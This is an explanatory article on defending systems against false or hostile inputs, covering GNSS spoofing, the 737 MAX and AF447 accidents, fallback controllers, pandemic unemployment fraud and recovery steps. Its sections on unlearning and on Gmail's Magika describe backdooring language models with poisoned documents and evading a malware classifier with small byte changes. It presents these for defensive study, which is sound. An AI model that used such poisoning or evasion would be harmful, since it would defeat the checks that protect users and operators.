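Ships broadcast their position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and tracking companies look for signs of interference in these broadcasts. PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS* reports that one such company, Windward, counted an average of 5,131 jamming incidents a day in the third quarter of 2026, up 0.9% from the previous quarter. The number of different ships affected rose 11.7% to 124,235.

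Such counts work best for large errors. Affected ships' positions jumped by 6,300 kilometres on average in early 2025, according to *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port* (Schuler, 2025). A false shift of 500 metres could put a ship on a reef but would be hard to find in its track.

The Strait of Hormuz is among the worst-affected areas. UA.News' *Captains urged to navigate without GPS amid Iran-linked jamming* reports expert testimony to British members of parliament that jamming affected 970 ships a day there in June 2026. The article also places 98% of the world's recorded jamming incidents in the Gulf area. That figure can't apply to jamming in general, since most of the regions on EASA's list are elsewhere.

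### A false position inside an aircraft

Many systems on an airliner use satellite position and time, so one false signal can cause several faults at once. EASA's July safety bulletin, *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), describes the effects. Crews usually notice jamming immediately because systems lose the signal. With spoofing, the aircraft may simply appear in the wrong place on the map. No alert tells the crew whether they face jamming or spoofing. Aircraft have made turns that nobody commanded and left their cleared routes. They may also broadcast the false position to controllers and other aircraft.

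A wrong time or date can disrupt the flight management computer and the fuel calculation. It may also cause the text messaging system between crews and controllers to discard messages.

The terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position and path with a stored map of the ground. If the position or height is false, it can sound a "PULL UP" warning when there is no terrain nearby, even in cruising flight. Some crews have responded by climbing rapidly without coordinating with air traffic control. This risks a collision with another aircraft while the terrain warning takes priority over traffic alerts.

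These problems can continue after the aircraft leaves the area. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that in a significant number of cases, receivers exposed to interference took more than 30 minutes to recover. An airliner covers roughly 400 kilometres in that time. Some receivers don't recover for the rest of the flight. EASA warns that the position or height can also be misleading later, for example during the approach, when the aircraft really is close to the ground.

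### The grounding of the *Marco Polo*

The best-documented case of a ship following a false position involved no attacker. On 22 October 2023, the ferry *Marco Polo* was sailing along the Swedish coast with 75 people on board. The Swedish Accident Investigation Authority's *MARCO POLO* (2025) reports that just before 2 am, outdated software caused the date in one of the ferry's two GPS receivers to jump to 5 March 2004. The electronic chart rejected that receiver's signal and switched to *dead reckoning*, which estimates the position from the last known one, the compass and the speed.

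Alarms sounded repeatedly for ten minutes during a change of watch. The crew acknowledged them all but did nothing else. The officer going off duty had seen similar faults before and assumed his successor knew what to do. After that, only small markings on the chart display showed that the position was an estimate.

The chart's calculation used a drift of two degrees to the right, but the ship was drifting two to three degrees to the left. At 17 knots, an error of four to five degrees puts a ship 2.4 to 3 nautical miles off course after two hours. The ferry passed on the wrong side of an island in fog and hit a shoal at 5:13 am. The chart still showed it on the planned route, so the ferry continued and ran aground again eleven minutes later. An hour after that, the rescue centre told the master that he appeared to be aground, and he replied that the chart showed 30 metres of water. Between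 49 and 81 cubic metres of heavy fuel oil leaked out.

The crew could have discovered the error in several ways. The second GPS receiver was working and supplied the ship's AIS broadcasts, so the rescue centre knew the ship's true position. The radar showed land on both sides. The echo sounder, which measures depth, had been off since departure. Investigators blamed inadequate procedures for navigating after a loss of GPS and the crew's reliance on a single method. A Swedish monitoring network had detected no GPS disruption in the bay.

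The evidence is weaker for the container ship *MSC Antonia*, which ran aground near Jeddah on 10 May 2025. Schuler reported that Windward considered spoofing the likely cause, and two days later presented another tracking company's analysis as confirmation in *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (2025). Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) reports that the ship's AIS track had jumped about, at one point placing it some 80 kilometres inland. VesselTracker says a British maritime security office had warned of interference near Jeddah the day before the grounding.

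This is good evidence of interference, but it doesn't establish that a false position misled the crew. Few crews would believe their ship was 80 kilometres inland. The *Marco Polo* broadcast a correct position while its chart showed a false one, so AIS data don't show what a crew saw. The crew of the *MSC Antonia* may have steered by a false position, or they may have lost GPS and then navigated badly. Recordings from the bridge could help settle which happened.

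### What the countermeasures can and can't catch

| Countermeasure | In civilian use? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency checks among satellites | Yes | False signals that agree with each other |
| Comparison with inertial sensors | Yes, on airliners | Slow shifts in position |
| Direction-sensing antennas | Not yet on airliners | Several transmitters in different directions |
| Signed Galileo signals | Yes, but not on airliners | Genuine signals sent again with a delay, and jamming |
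| Ground-based beacons | Yes, with gaps in coverage | Imitation of the beacon itself |

A receiver usually picks up more than the four satellites it needs, so it can check whether its measured distances to them agree. With five satellites it can detect one wrong distance, and with six it can usually identify which one is wrong. This works well when a satellite fails, but a spoofer can imitate all the satellites at once and make each distance match what a receiver 5 kilometres to the west would measure. The distances then agree, as the falsified flow meter readings did in the earlier example.

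The spoofer also has to get the time right. If every false signal arrives a thousandth of a second late, the position stays the same but the receiver's clock moves by a thousandth of a second. A receiver with a good clock could detect that jump. EASA advises crews to compare satellite time with other clocks, but a person comparing two displays will notice only errors of about a second or more.

An inertial unit uses no outside signals, so radio signals can't jam or spoof it. Comparing its position with the satellite position can therefore reveal spoofing. But airliner units typically drift by about one nautical mile per hour, so after three hours without an outside fix, a difference of three nautical miles could be ordinary drift. The comparison exposes a sudden jump of 50 nautical miles, but not a false position that moves away at one nautical mile per hour, or about half a metre per second.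 The check also works only if satellite data haven't corrected the inertial position, because a combined estimate would follow the false signal.

Real satellites are spread across the sky, while a single spoofer's signals all come from one direction. A direction-sensing antenna can detect this from tiny differences in when a signal reaches each of its elements, and then suppress that direction. With $n$ elements it can suppress at most $n-1$ directions, so enough separate transmitters can defeat it. Armed forces already use such antennas. In civil aviation, a standards group had only just started to evaluate them, according to EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026).

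Europe's Galileo satellites have offered signed data as an operational service since 2025. Each satellite attaches a code computed with a secret key, and reveals the key a little later. A forger can't compute the code before the key is public, and a receiver that knows roughly what time it is will reject codes that arrive afterwards. But the signature doesn't cover the signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate its distance from the satellite, so an attacker can record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay, and the signatures remain valid. Passenger aircraft can't use the service yet. The RNT Foundation, which campaigns for backups to satellite navigation, notes in its *European Aviation Action Plan for GNSS Interference* (2026) that GPS is the only satellite navigation system these aircraft are authorised to use.

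Ground-based beacons give an aircraft its bearing, its distance or a path to the runway. Their signals are much stronger than satellite signals but carry no signature either. On 9 November the interference disrupted satellite-based approaches to Amsterdam, but all seven flights landed safely with help from controllers. EASA and EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, warn that beacons are scarce in some areas. In very severe cases, interference has disrupted the flights that calibrate them. EASA also tells airlines to make sure the backup for a broken system doesn't depend on satellites.

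Ships far from shore have no comparable beacons. In October 2026 the British coastguard agency advised mariners to practise fixing their position by radar, landmarks and stars, PortNews reports.

### Warnings that are usually false

New equipment will take years to reach most aircraft. A draft standard would require receivers to recover once they leave the affected area. But EASA and EUROCONTROL schedule broader upgrades for after 2030, which would let aircraft detect and report spoofing. Until then, crews have to recognise interference from odd behaviour such as a shifted map or a wrong clock. The action plan describes their training as uneven and says flight simulators can reproduce little or none of this behaviour. It aims to make such simulations available by 2028.

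Repeated false warnings can also teach crews to ignore real ones. IATA's crew reports include 8,896 of terrain warnings, or about one per 5,300 flights. Suppose all of these were false and one flight in a million gets a genuine warning. There would then be about 190 false warnings for every real one, and a pilot who assumed the next warning was false would be right 99.5% of the time.

Near the ground, crews should still respond to terrain warnings even if only one in 200 is real, because an unnecessary climb is usually far less harmful than ignoring a real warning. At 11,000 metres, the warning must be false because no mountain is that high, and a sudden climb can only add to the danger. The crew can confirm their height with the barometric altimeter, which uses air pressure instead of satellites.

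A sensible procedure would therefore depend on height and on whether the crew can confirm their position by other means. Airlines and air traffic services have no common procedure. The action plan calls for one, and EASA and EUROCONTROL were due in 2026 to support a proposal to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency.

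## Limit the damage and recover

Engineers also limit how much harm a wrong action can do, because many automated systems act on a false input before anyone has looked at it. A pilot who gets a false terrain warning, by contrast, can still decide not to climb. Unlike a filter or a sensor check, a limit on harm works even when nobody has recognised the input as false.

### Caps on automatic actions

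Suppose an online shop's software pays refunds without human approval. It pays at most $a$ dollars per refund and at most $r$ refunds an hour, and the staff need $T$ hours to notice that something is wrong. Bogus claims can then cost the shop at most

$$a \times r \times T .$$

With refunds of up to \$50, 40 refunds an hour and a night of 12 hours, that is \$24,000.

A cap on total daily refunds limits the loss even if nobody notices the fraud. If the software may pay out $5,000 a day, bogus claims totaling $2,000 an hour use that up in two and a half hours, and a person must review every later refund that day. Honest customers have to wait too, so established ones should have a separate allowance.

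A cap on each action does little if the software can repeat the action. The Boeing 737 MAX had such a cap.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two 737 MAXs crashed shortly after takeoff, killing everyone on board. Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with 157. The US Federal Aviation Administration's final review describes how, in each aircraft, wrong data from a single angle-of-attack sensor set off the same software (FAA, 2020).

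The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and further forward. In a few situations, such as close to a stall, they make the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing corrected this with software called MCAS. When the angle of attack is high, MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. It activates only when the pilots are flying by hand with the flaps up.

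The accidents then developed as follows:

1. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, and that sensor read too high. On the Lion Air aircraft it was a replacement that somebody had miscalibrated during an earlier repair.
2. MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots moved the stabiliser back with an electric switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, which acted again five seconds later.
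3. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from wherever it was. After several commands, the pilots could no longer keep the nose up with the control column.

Any correction by the pilots, however short, reset the MCAS software, so each time they corrected too little, the stabiliser ended up further out of place. If MCAS moved the stabiliser by 2 units and the pilots moved it back by 1.5, ten rounds would leave it 5 units out of place.

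Nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised procedure for a stabiliser that moves by itself. This was an interim measure, and it relied on pilots to recognise the fault and respond. The second crash came four months later, and the FAA grounded the aircraft after three days. It allowed the MAX to return in November 2020 with these changes:

| What failed | What changed |
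|---|---|
| One wrong sensor could activate MCAS | The software compares both sensors, and MCAS doesn't use them if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Releasing the switch let MCAS act again | MCAS acts once, and can act again only after the angle has returned to a low value |
| Repeated commands added up | MCAS stops at a stabiliser position that leaves the pilots enough control |
| Crews couldn't manage the stabiliser and the many alerts | Eight new or revised procedures, and more training |
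| The alert for disagreeing sensors worked only if the airline had chosen an optional indicator | The alert works on every aircraft |
| A rare computer fault could also move the stabiliser | A monitor across the flight control computers shuts down wrong commands |
| A repair left a sensor miscalibrated | An independent check follows each repair, and airlines had to test both sensors before flying the aircraft again |

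Two sensors are enough here because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS, which matters only in conditions that airliners rarely enter. The comparison still misses errors below 5.5 degrees and ice that freezes both sensors at the same angle. In those cases, the second and third changes limit what MCAS can do, because neither depends on a correct reading.

The FAA had approved the original design, so its approval of the new one is not strong evidence on its own. But it also had the changes reviewed by experts who had taken no part in the first certification, and it watched airline crews use the new software in simulators. It concluded that no failure of the system now requires exceptional skill or immediate action from pilots.

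### Isolation and circuit breakers

A failing component can stop a system that barely needs it. Suppose a shop's website has 100 workers, programs that each handle one request at a time. Twenty requests arrive per second, and five of them need an outside service that checks addresses. The service normally answers in a tenth of a second. When it fails, each of those five requests waits 30 seconds before giving up, so they would tie up

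$$5 \times 30 = 150$$

workers. After about 20 seconds no workers are left, and the website stops serving the other three quarters of its visitors too.

*Isolation* prevents this by giving each component its own share of the resources. If address checks may use at most 20 workers, the other 80 remain available for other work. Hardware can be isolated too. As part of the 737 MAX redesign, Boeing separated wires in the system that moves the stabiliser, so that damage in one place is less likely to affect several circuits.

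A *circuit breaker* stops the calls to the failing component:

1. The program keeps track of recent calls. If, say, half of the last 20 failed, the breaker opens.
2. While it is open, the program doesn't call the service and immediately uses a substitute answer or reports an error.
3. After 30 seconds the program makes one trial call. If it succeeds, the breaker closes and normal calls resume. Otherwise the program waits another 30 seconds.

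The breaker frees the workers and stops retries that can prolong an overload. But an attacker who finds inputs that make the service fail can open the breaker for everyone by sending a few of them. Counting failures separately for each customer makes that harder. The program also needs a sensible substitute answer while the breaker is open. A shipping program can accept an unchecked address because the parcel will usually arrive, but if a bank approves every payment while its fraud check is down, thieves have a reason to disable the check.

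### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers can also let a complex program run while keeping a simple one ready to take over. Suppose a fast but unproven program sorts a list of numbers. A checker quickly tests whether the numbers are in order and none are missing. If the check fails, a slow program that engineers have proved correct sorts the original list, so the final answer is right whatever the fast program does.

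Lui Sha described this principle in a 2001 paper. The paper's main point, according to Foo's slides on it, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, is that one simple, dependable core that keeps the critical functions going improves reliability more than having different versions of a program. Crenshaw (2008), who wrote her dissertation under Sha, argues that in many settings the approach can combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

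Sha's *Simplex* design applies the principle to machines. A high-performance controller normally runs the machine, a simpler controller serves as a backup, and a decision module chooses between them. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), for example, the high-performance controller can be one trained by machine learning, and the simpler one a traditional controller with safety guarantees.

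*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines when to switch to the simple controller. A state is *admissible* if it breaks no safety constraint or operating limit. It is *recoverable* if the simple controller can take over and keep the system safe from then on. A car heading towards a wall one metre away at 72 km/h is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but the state isn't recoverable because the car can't stop in time.

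Suppose the car's simple controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared. From speed $v$ it needs $v^2/(2 \times 5)$ metres to stop, which is 40 metres at 72 km/h (20 metres per second). If the decision module checks every tenth of a second, the complex controller could accelerate between checks, say at 3 metres per second squared. The car would then cover 2.0 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second, from which it needs 41.2 metres to stop. The module therefore has to switch to the simple controller as soon as the gap is below 43.2 metres.

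This calculation assumes the distance is right. If the sensor reads 3 metres too far, the car may brake 3 metres too late and hit the wall. Engineers can add the largest plausible sensor bias to the margin, here another 3 metres, but they have to know how large it might be. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and only while the simple controller and decision module run correctly in every cycle. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the design to the software that interprets sensor data, because copies of a learned program tend to share faults.

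A wide margin also makes the system switch when it doesn't need to. A common shortcut is to describe the recoverable states with one fixed ellipsoid, according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026). This makes the check fast, but in systems with complicated dynamics the ellipsoid leaves out many states from which the simple controller could recover.

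Proving that the simple controller is safe can be difficult as well. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a survey, describes an alternative: the software keeps computing safe escape paths while the machine runs and can fall back on the latest one at any time. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checking safety during operation in this way can replace the advance proof. In one of its case studies, neural networks flew groups of F-16s without collisions, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. The proof covers the aircraft as modelled, so the guarantee depends on the model's accuracy.

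The survey's example of a backup controller comes from an automatic system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. The controller performs a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre. One fixed response suits that danger because climbing is nearly always right when the ground is close. Choosing a fallback is harder when acting and waiting both hurt people.

### Continue or stop: unemployment claims in the pandemic

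A system with unreliable inputs can stop if waiting harms nobody. MCAS can switch itself off, and curl could close its report form for a month. But when a benefits office stops paying, people go without income, and if it keeps paying, it loses money to thieves. California's Employment Development Department (EDD) made both mistakes during the Covid-19 pandemic.

*Unemployment Insurance* (2023), from the federal auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), estimates that fraud across the country totaled between $100 billion and $135 billion from April 2020 to May 2023, or 11–15% of all unemployment benefits paid. The Department of Labor replied that the method "likely overestimates the level of fraud", as Government Executive's *Pandemic unemployment fraud as high as $135B, watchdog says* (2023) reports. The estimate extrapolates from a sample, and states had identified only $5.3 billion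 in fraudulent overpayments. They had recovered $1.2 billion, according to GAO, so most of the stolen money was still missing whichever total is right.

California's Legislative Analyst's Office, a nonpartisan adviser to the state's lawmakers, described in *The 2022-23 Budget* (2022) how unemployment claims overwhelmed the state's Employment Development Department (EDD). About 40,000 people a week normally claimed benefits, but an average of 500,000 a week did so in the first two months of the pandemic. EDD sent about 40% of applications to its staff for identity checks. Staff could process 2,000 claims a day but received 24,000 a day that summer, so the backlog reached 1.7 million in September. They found one fraudulent claim for every 500 they flagged for closer review.

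Meanwhile, thieves were claiming from a new federal programme for self-employed people. EDD had no employer records to check these claims against, and it automatically backdated benefits to the start of the pandemic, so a first payment could be several thousand dollars.

In December 2020, a contractor for California's Employment Development Department (EDD) scored nearly 10 million earlier claims for signs of fraud. EDD suspended 1.1 million of them without notice and told the claimants to prove their identity. At least 600,000 of the suspended claims were genuine. The 1.1 million figure comes from the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, while KQED and ABC10 report 1.4 million suspended accounts. In early 2021, ABC10 reported that hundreds of thousands of people had gone at least a month without benefits.

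The filter's decision rule from earlier also works here if it includes the cost of delay. Let $p$ be the share of suspended claims that are bogus, and let $h$ be the harm that one delayed dollar does to an honest claimant, compared with the loss of one stolen dollar. Suspending payments for another week is worthwhile if

$$p > (1-p)\,h .$$

In California $p$ was at most 45%, since 600,000 of 1.1 million claims were genuine. The harm $h$ grows with time, because people can often cover one week from savings but not a month's rent. Suppose $h$ is 0.2 in the first week, 0.4 in the second and so on. The table shows the result for each $100 of suspended weekly benefits.

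| Week of the freeze | Kept from thieves | Harm to honest claimants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $45 | $11 |
| 2 | $45 | $22 |
| 4 | $45 | $44 |
| 5 | $45 | $55 |
| 8 | $45 | $88 |

With these assumed harms, a freeze is reasonable for four weeks, after which EDD should resume payments to anyone it hasn't checked. Among the claims that staff reviewed by hand, one in 500 was fraudulent. For those claims, even the first week of a freeze would have done about $20 of harm for every 20 cents it kept from thieves. Staff may have missed some fraud, but they would have had to miss about 99% of it for even a one-week freeze to be justified.

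The California State Auditor (2021) found that EDD did not measure how well any of its fraud tools worked, so EDD couldn't have done this calculation. The true $p$ was probably below 45%, because honest people may have failed to respond after their benefits ran out or they gave up. LAO raises the same objection to EDD's own fraud estimates.

EDD took two other measures that fell between paying everyone and paying no one. In September 2020, it stopped automatically backdating claims from self-employed people, which effectively capped the first payment. Fraudulent claims then fell dramatically, according to LAO, but EDD also began blocking multiple claims from one address that September, so the end of automatic backdating may not explain the whole drop. In July 2021, EDD began paying people while they waited for an eligibility interview, instead of holding their money until afterwards.

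### Handing control to people

Designers often have software switch itself off and hand control to a person when its inputs appear unreliable. The crash of Air France Flight 447 shows how hard taking over can be.

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic with 228 people on board. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. According to BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The computers detected that the measured speeds disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected, followed soon after by the automatic throttle. The flight controls also switched to a mode without stall protection.

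According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the pilot flying moved his stick from side to side almost as far as it would go and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet per minute and lost speed. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and lasted 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The captain returned to the cockpit after about a minute and a half and didn't recognise the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

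The left display showed false speeds for only 29 seconds and the right one for at most 61. By then the aircraft was outside the range in which it could fly normally, and correct speeds alone could not bring it back.

Several features of the cockpit made the task harder:

- No message clearly told the pilots that the computers had found the speeds inconsistent.
- An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds and may have masked the stall warning.
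- The flight director, which shows pilots where to point the nose, disappeared and reappeared several times. At one point it recommended a climb.
- The stall warning stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the software then treated the angle of attack as invalid. Lowering the nose, which was the right response, could raise the speed and start the warning again.

The co-pilots had never practised hand flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. They noticed that the speeds were wrong but never began the procedure. The BEA found that crews in earlier incidents had also often failed to apply it, and had doubted the stall warning. The safety case assumed that a crew would steady the aircraft before diagnosing the fault, but this crew lost control of the flight path at the start and then couldn't work out why.

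Software could give the pilots time to work out what has happened by holding the nose angle and thrust. Before the disconnection the aircraft was flying level, and for the next minute it mainly needed suitable values of both. The software should use stored values for level flight rather than the latest ones, because the engines happened to be running at 84% when level flight required 95%. The idea is plausible, since BEA concluded that even the imprecise corrections the second co-pilot called out would have been sufficient in the short term. But it is an inference from one accident, and the software would need a reliable sensor for nose angle.

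A display should name the suspect input and remove any guidance that depends on it. Software should distinguish an angle of attack it can't measure from a safe one. BEA recommended regular training in stall recovery, including at high altitude, and asked regulators to consider an angle-of-attack display for pilots. These recommendations fit what went wrong, but BEA did not test whether a crew with such a display would have recovered.

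The 737 MAX redesign has somewhat better evidence because airline crews tried it in simulators. But pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong, so these tests probably underestimate how much a real fault would surprise them. The FAA also set a stricter requirement: safety after a stabiliser fault must not depend on how quickly pilots carry out a procedure.

French courts have disagreed about who is responsible for a failed handover. In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter, reversing a 2023 acquittal. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) quotes the presiding judge as saying the lower court had ignored the chain of causes behind the pilots' actions. Both companies said they would appeal, according to the Associated Press's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France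 guilty* (2026).

### Recovering in the right order

Once the immediate danger is over, the operator has to undo the effects of the bad input. The order of the repair steps matters, because a hasty repair can destroy the evidence or let the same input in again.

1. Stop the intake, or isolate the sensor, so that the damage stops growing.
2. Save the logs, queues and raw inputs before restarting anything. Searchers needed 23 months to recover Flight 447's recorders from the seabed, and BEA recommended studying whether airliners should regularly transmit basic flight data.
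3. Identify the decisions that used the bad input.
4. Reverse them, starting with those that harm people most while they wait.
5. Restore data and models from a copy made before the first bad input.
6. Reopen gradually and check a sample of the new decisions at each stage.

The third step is much easier if the system records its readings as well as its pass/fail results. Suppose a cold store has to discard food that gets warmer than 5 degrees, and its thermometer turns out to read 3 degrees too low. On days when it read below 2 degrees, the food was still safe. Staff need to investigate only the days with readings between 2 and 5. If the system recorded only "passed", they have to investigate every day since someone last checked the thermometer.

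California's Employment Development Department (EDD) had Bank of America freeze 344,000 debit cards but had no plan for unfreezing only those of legitimate claimants, according to the California State Auditor. More than 600,000 honest people eventually restored their claims by proving who they were, after weeks of missed payments (LAO, 2022). An operator who automates a mass suspension should first automate the reversal and test it on a few accounts.

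Backups have to go back further than the time it takes to discover a problem. If false records enter a database unnoticed for 60 days and the operator keeps each backup for only 30, every copy contains some of them. Restoring an old copy also removes the genuine records added since, so the operator needs the saved inputs to add those back.

### Removing what a model has learned

Restoring a clean copy is harder when a model has trained on the bad data, though some models allow a shortcut. If a spam filter works by counting words, an engineer can subtract the word counts of the false examples and get exactly the filter that would have existed without them.

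Most current models learn in steps that depend on earlier ones, so subtracting the change that a bad value first caused doesn't reliably undo its effect. Suppose a model has one setting, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each training value. A bogus 10 followed by two genuine 2s moves the setting to 5, then 3.5, then 2.75. Without the 10, it would have moved to 1 and then 1.5. Subtracting the initial shift of 5 from 2.75 gives −2.25, which is further from 1.5 than the uncorrected result. The right amount to subtract is 1.25, which is easy to calculate for a model this small. But a neural network may have billions of settings that affect one another, and the only dependable method is to repeat the training without the bad data.

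Going back to an intermediate copy of the model saves little retraining if the bad data are scattered. Souly and colleagues needed about 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor. If 250 documents appear at random points during training, the first one appears 0.4% of the way through on average, so the developer has to repeat the other 99.6%.

In 2021 Bourtoule and colleagues proposed splitting the training data into parts, training a separate model on each and combining the models' answers. With ten parts, removing one document means retraining only one model, which is a tenth of the work. But 250 poisoned documents spread at random would almost certainly land in all ten parts, so every model would need retraining. The method helps against poisoning mainly if the developer puts all the data from one source in the same part. Each model also trains on less data, which tends to make it less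 accurate.

*Approximate unlearning* avoids most of the retraining by adjusting the finished model until it seems to have forgotten the unwanted examples. In 2025, Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several methods on image classifiers and language models, and found that they failed to remove the effects of poisoning even with a fairly large computing budget. The same year, Zhang and colleagues found that language models retained an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge after unlearning methods designed to preserve the models' usefulness. That rose to 83% when they compressed the models by storing each setting less precisely, so the methods had hidden most of the knowledge without deleting it.

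Further training on clean data is no more dependable, because a backdoor can survive it, as in the experiments described earlier. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't easily test whether the backdoor is gone.

All these methods except further clean training also require knowing which examples were bad. The most useful precautions therefore come before training: recording where each document came from and keeping the previous model ready for use. If the developer discovers poisoning, they can return to the older model the same day, then retrain without the suspect source.

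## Test the defences and judge the results

An operator can wait for a real flood or faulty sensor to find out whether the defences work, or cause one on purpose. A *load test* sends more traffic than usual, an *attack test* has skilled people try to defeat the defences, and *fault injection* adds known errors to sensor data.

Five measures cover most of what the operator needs to know: the share of genuine inputs lost, the share of bogus inputs accepted, the time to detect a problem, the number of false alarms and the time to recover. All five should be measured at the same settings. The filter in the earlier example caught 99% of bogus inputs at its strict setting and rejected only 0.1% of genuine ones at its lenient setting, but no single setting achieved both, so reporting the two figures together would be misleading. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025),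 NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, also recommends evaluating a defence's accuracy and robustness together.

### Load tests

A load test has four steps:

1. Replay recorded genuine traffic at its normal rate, with a label that only the testers can see.
2. Add bogus traffic in stages, and hold each stage long enough to see whether the queues settle or keep growing.
3. At each stage, count the genuine requests that get a correct answer in time.
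4. Stop the bogus traffic and time how long goodput takes to return to normal.

The table shows the calculated goodput, with and without a filter, of the server that can handle 100 requests per second and receives 60 genuine ones. The server refuses excess requests at random, and each refusal takes a tenth of the work of handling a normal request. The filter sits in front of the server, removes 95% of bogus requests and 2% of genuine ones, and uses almost no computing power.

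| Bogus requests per second | Goodput without filter | Goodput with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 58.8 |
| 140 | 26.7 | 58.8 |
| 440 | 6.7 | 58.8 |
| 940 | 0 | 55.2 |
| 4,000 | 0 | 18.7 |

Goodput starts to fall at 40 bogus requests per second without the filter and at about 820 with it. The operator can compare the higher rate with the largest flood they expect. If measured goodput starts to fall at a lower rate than calculated, the calculation has left something out, such as a database that several services share.

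The fourth step shows whether retries keep the server overloaded after the flood ends.

Load tests often mislead because the test program waits for each answer before sending its next request. A hundred simulated users who each get an answer in a tenth of a second send 1,000 requests per second. If the server starts taking ten seconds per answer, they send only 10 per second. The flood shrinks just as the server starts to fail, and the results look much better than they should. The program should send requests on a fixed schedule, whether or not answers arrive, and include the requests that take the most server resources to answer.

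### Attack tests

An attack test starts with a written goal, such as getting a false refund paid. The operator gives a skilled team a budget, explains how the defence works, and lets the team change its inputs after each response. Explaining the defence saves the team from spending its budget on learning what a patient attacker would eventually find out.

The team records how many attempts and how much work it needed to succeed the first time, and how often the same method worked afterwards. The operator records when staff noticed the attack, how long they took to stop it and undo its effects, and how many genuine customers the defence turned away in the meantime. The team then attacks the repaired system, because a repair can leave a similar weakness open.

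These tests often mislead because the team attacks only one component. A fraud filter may resist every attempt while the appeal form triggers automatic payouts. A failed attack is also weak evidence that a system is secure, because another team might succeed in three weeks where the first found nothing in two.

### Gmail's malware scanner

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025), a study of how Gmail checks attachments, is a good model for testing a whole service. Running every specialised scanner on every file would take too much computing, so Gmail first looks for signs of known malware, then uses a machine-learning model called Magika, along with simpler tools, to identify the file's type and send it to the matching scanner. An attacker who makes Magika misidentify a PDF doesn't have to evade the PDF scanner, because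 the file never reaches it.

Google had published Magika, and Gmail was using the same version, so an attacker could practise on a copy without Google noticing. The model reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, from its beginning, middle and end. In tests on seven common formats, changing 13 bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify the file 90% of the time while keeping the file's format valid.

With Gmail's permission, the researchers then sent a malicious PDF to another account of their own, and Gmail delivered it. This result is more important because it shows that a weakness in one model could get a file past the whole service. But they sent only one file, which also had to get past Gmail's simpler file-type checks, and some recipients' computers might not have been able to open it. The 90% success rate is against Magika, and the rate against Gmail as a whole could be much lower.

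Nasr and colleagues then looked for a defence. They assumed that Google would keep its own version of the model secret and that the attacker would train substitute models to practise on.

| Defence | Against a limited attacker | Against a stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model and keep it secret | 35% success with 10 bytes changed | Nearly as good as attacking the model directly, with more substitutes |
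| Keep secret which bytes the model reads | Much less success with one substitute | Over 90% success with many substitutes |
| Train the model on attacked files | Resists small changes | Nearly 100% success with larger changes than in training |
| Make the published model respond differently from the secret one | Less success with no extra substitutes | Success rises with each substitute |

Training on attacked files also made Magika less accurate on ordinary ones. Its accuracy fell from 99% to 97% when the training covered changes of up to 10 bytes, and to below 90% when it covered changes of up to 15. The drop to 97% means 20,000 more misidentified files per million.

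Google adopted a different defence that the researchers had developed. Before the secret model reads the 1,536 bytes, the software scrambles them using a secret key and one round of AES, a standard cipher. Full AES uses at least ten rounds, but each extra round made the model less accurate. Against this defence, an attacker who had trained 512 substitute models with other keys had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file.

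Having to change fifty bytes isn't much of an obstacle in itself, since most common formats have room for more than a thousand altered bytes. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that a motivated attacker could change more, and that large random changes can still fool the model. An attacker could also fool it by testing many files on the live service. The original attack was so easy because attackers could practise on the published copy, and the fix mainly makes that copy useless for practice.

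### Why fixed test sets overstate robustness

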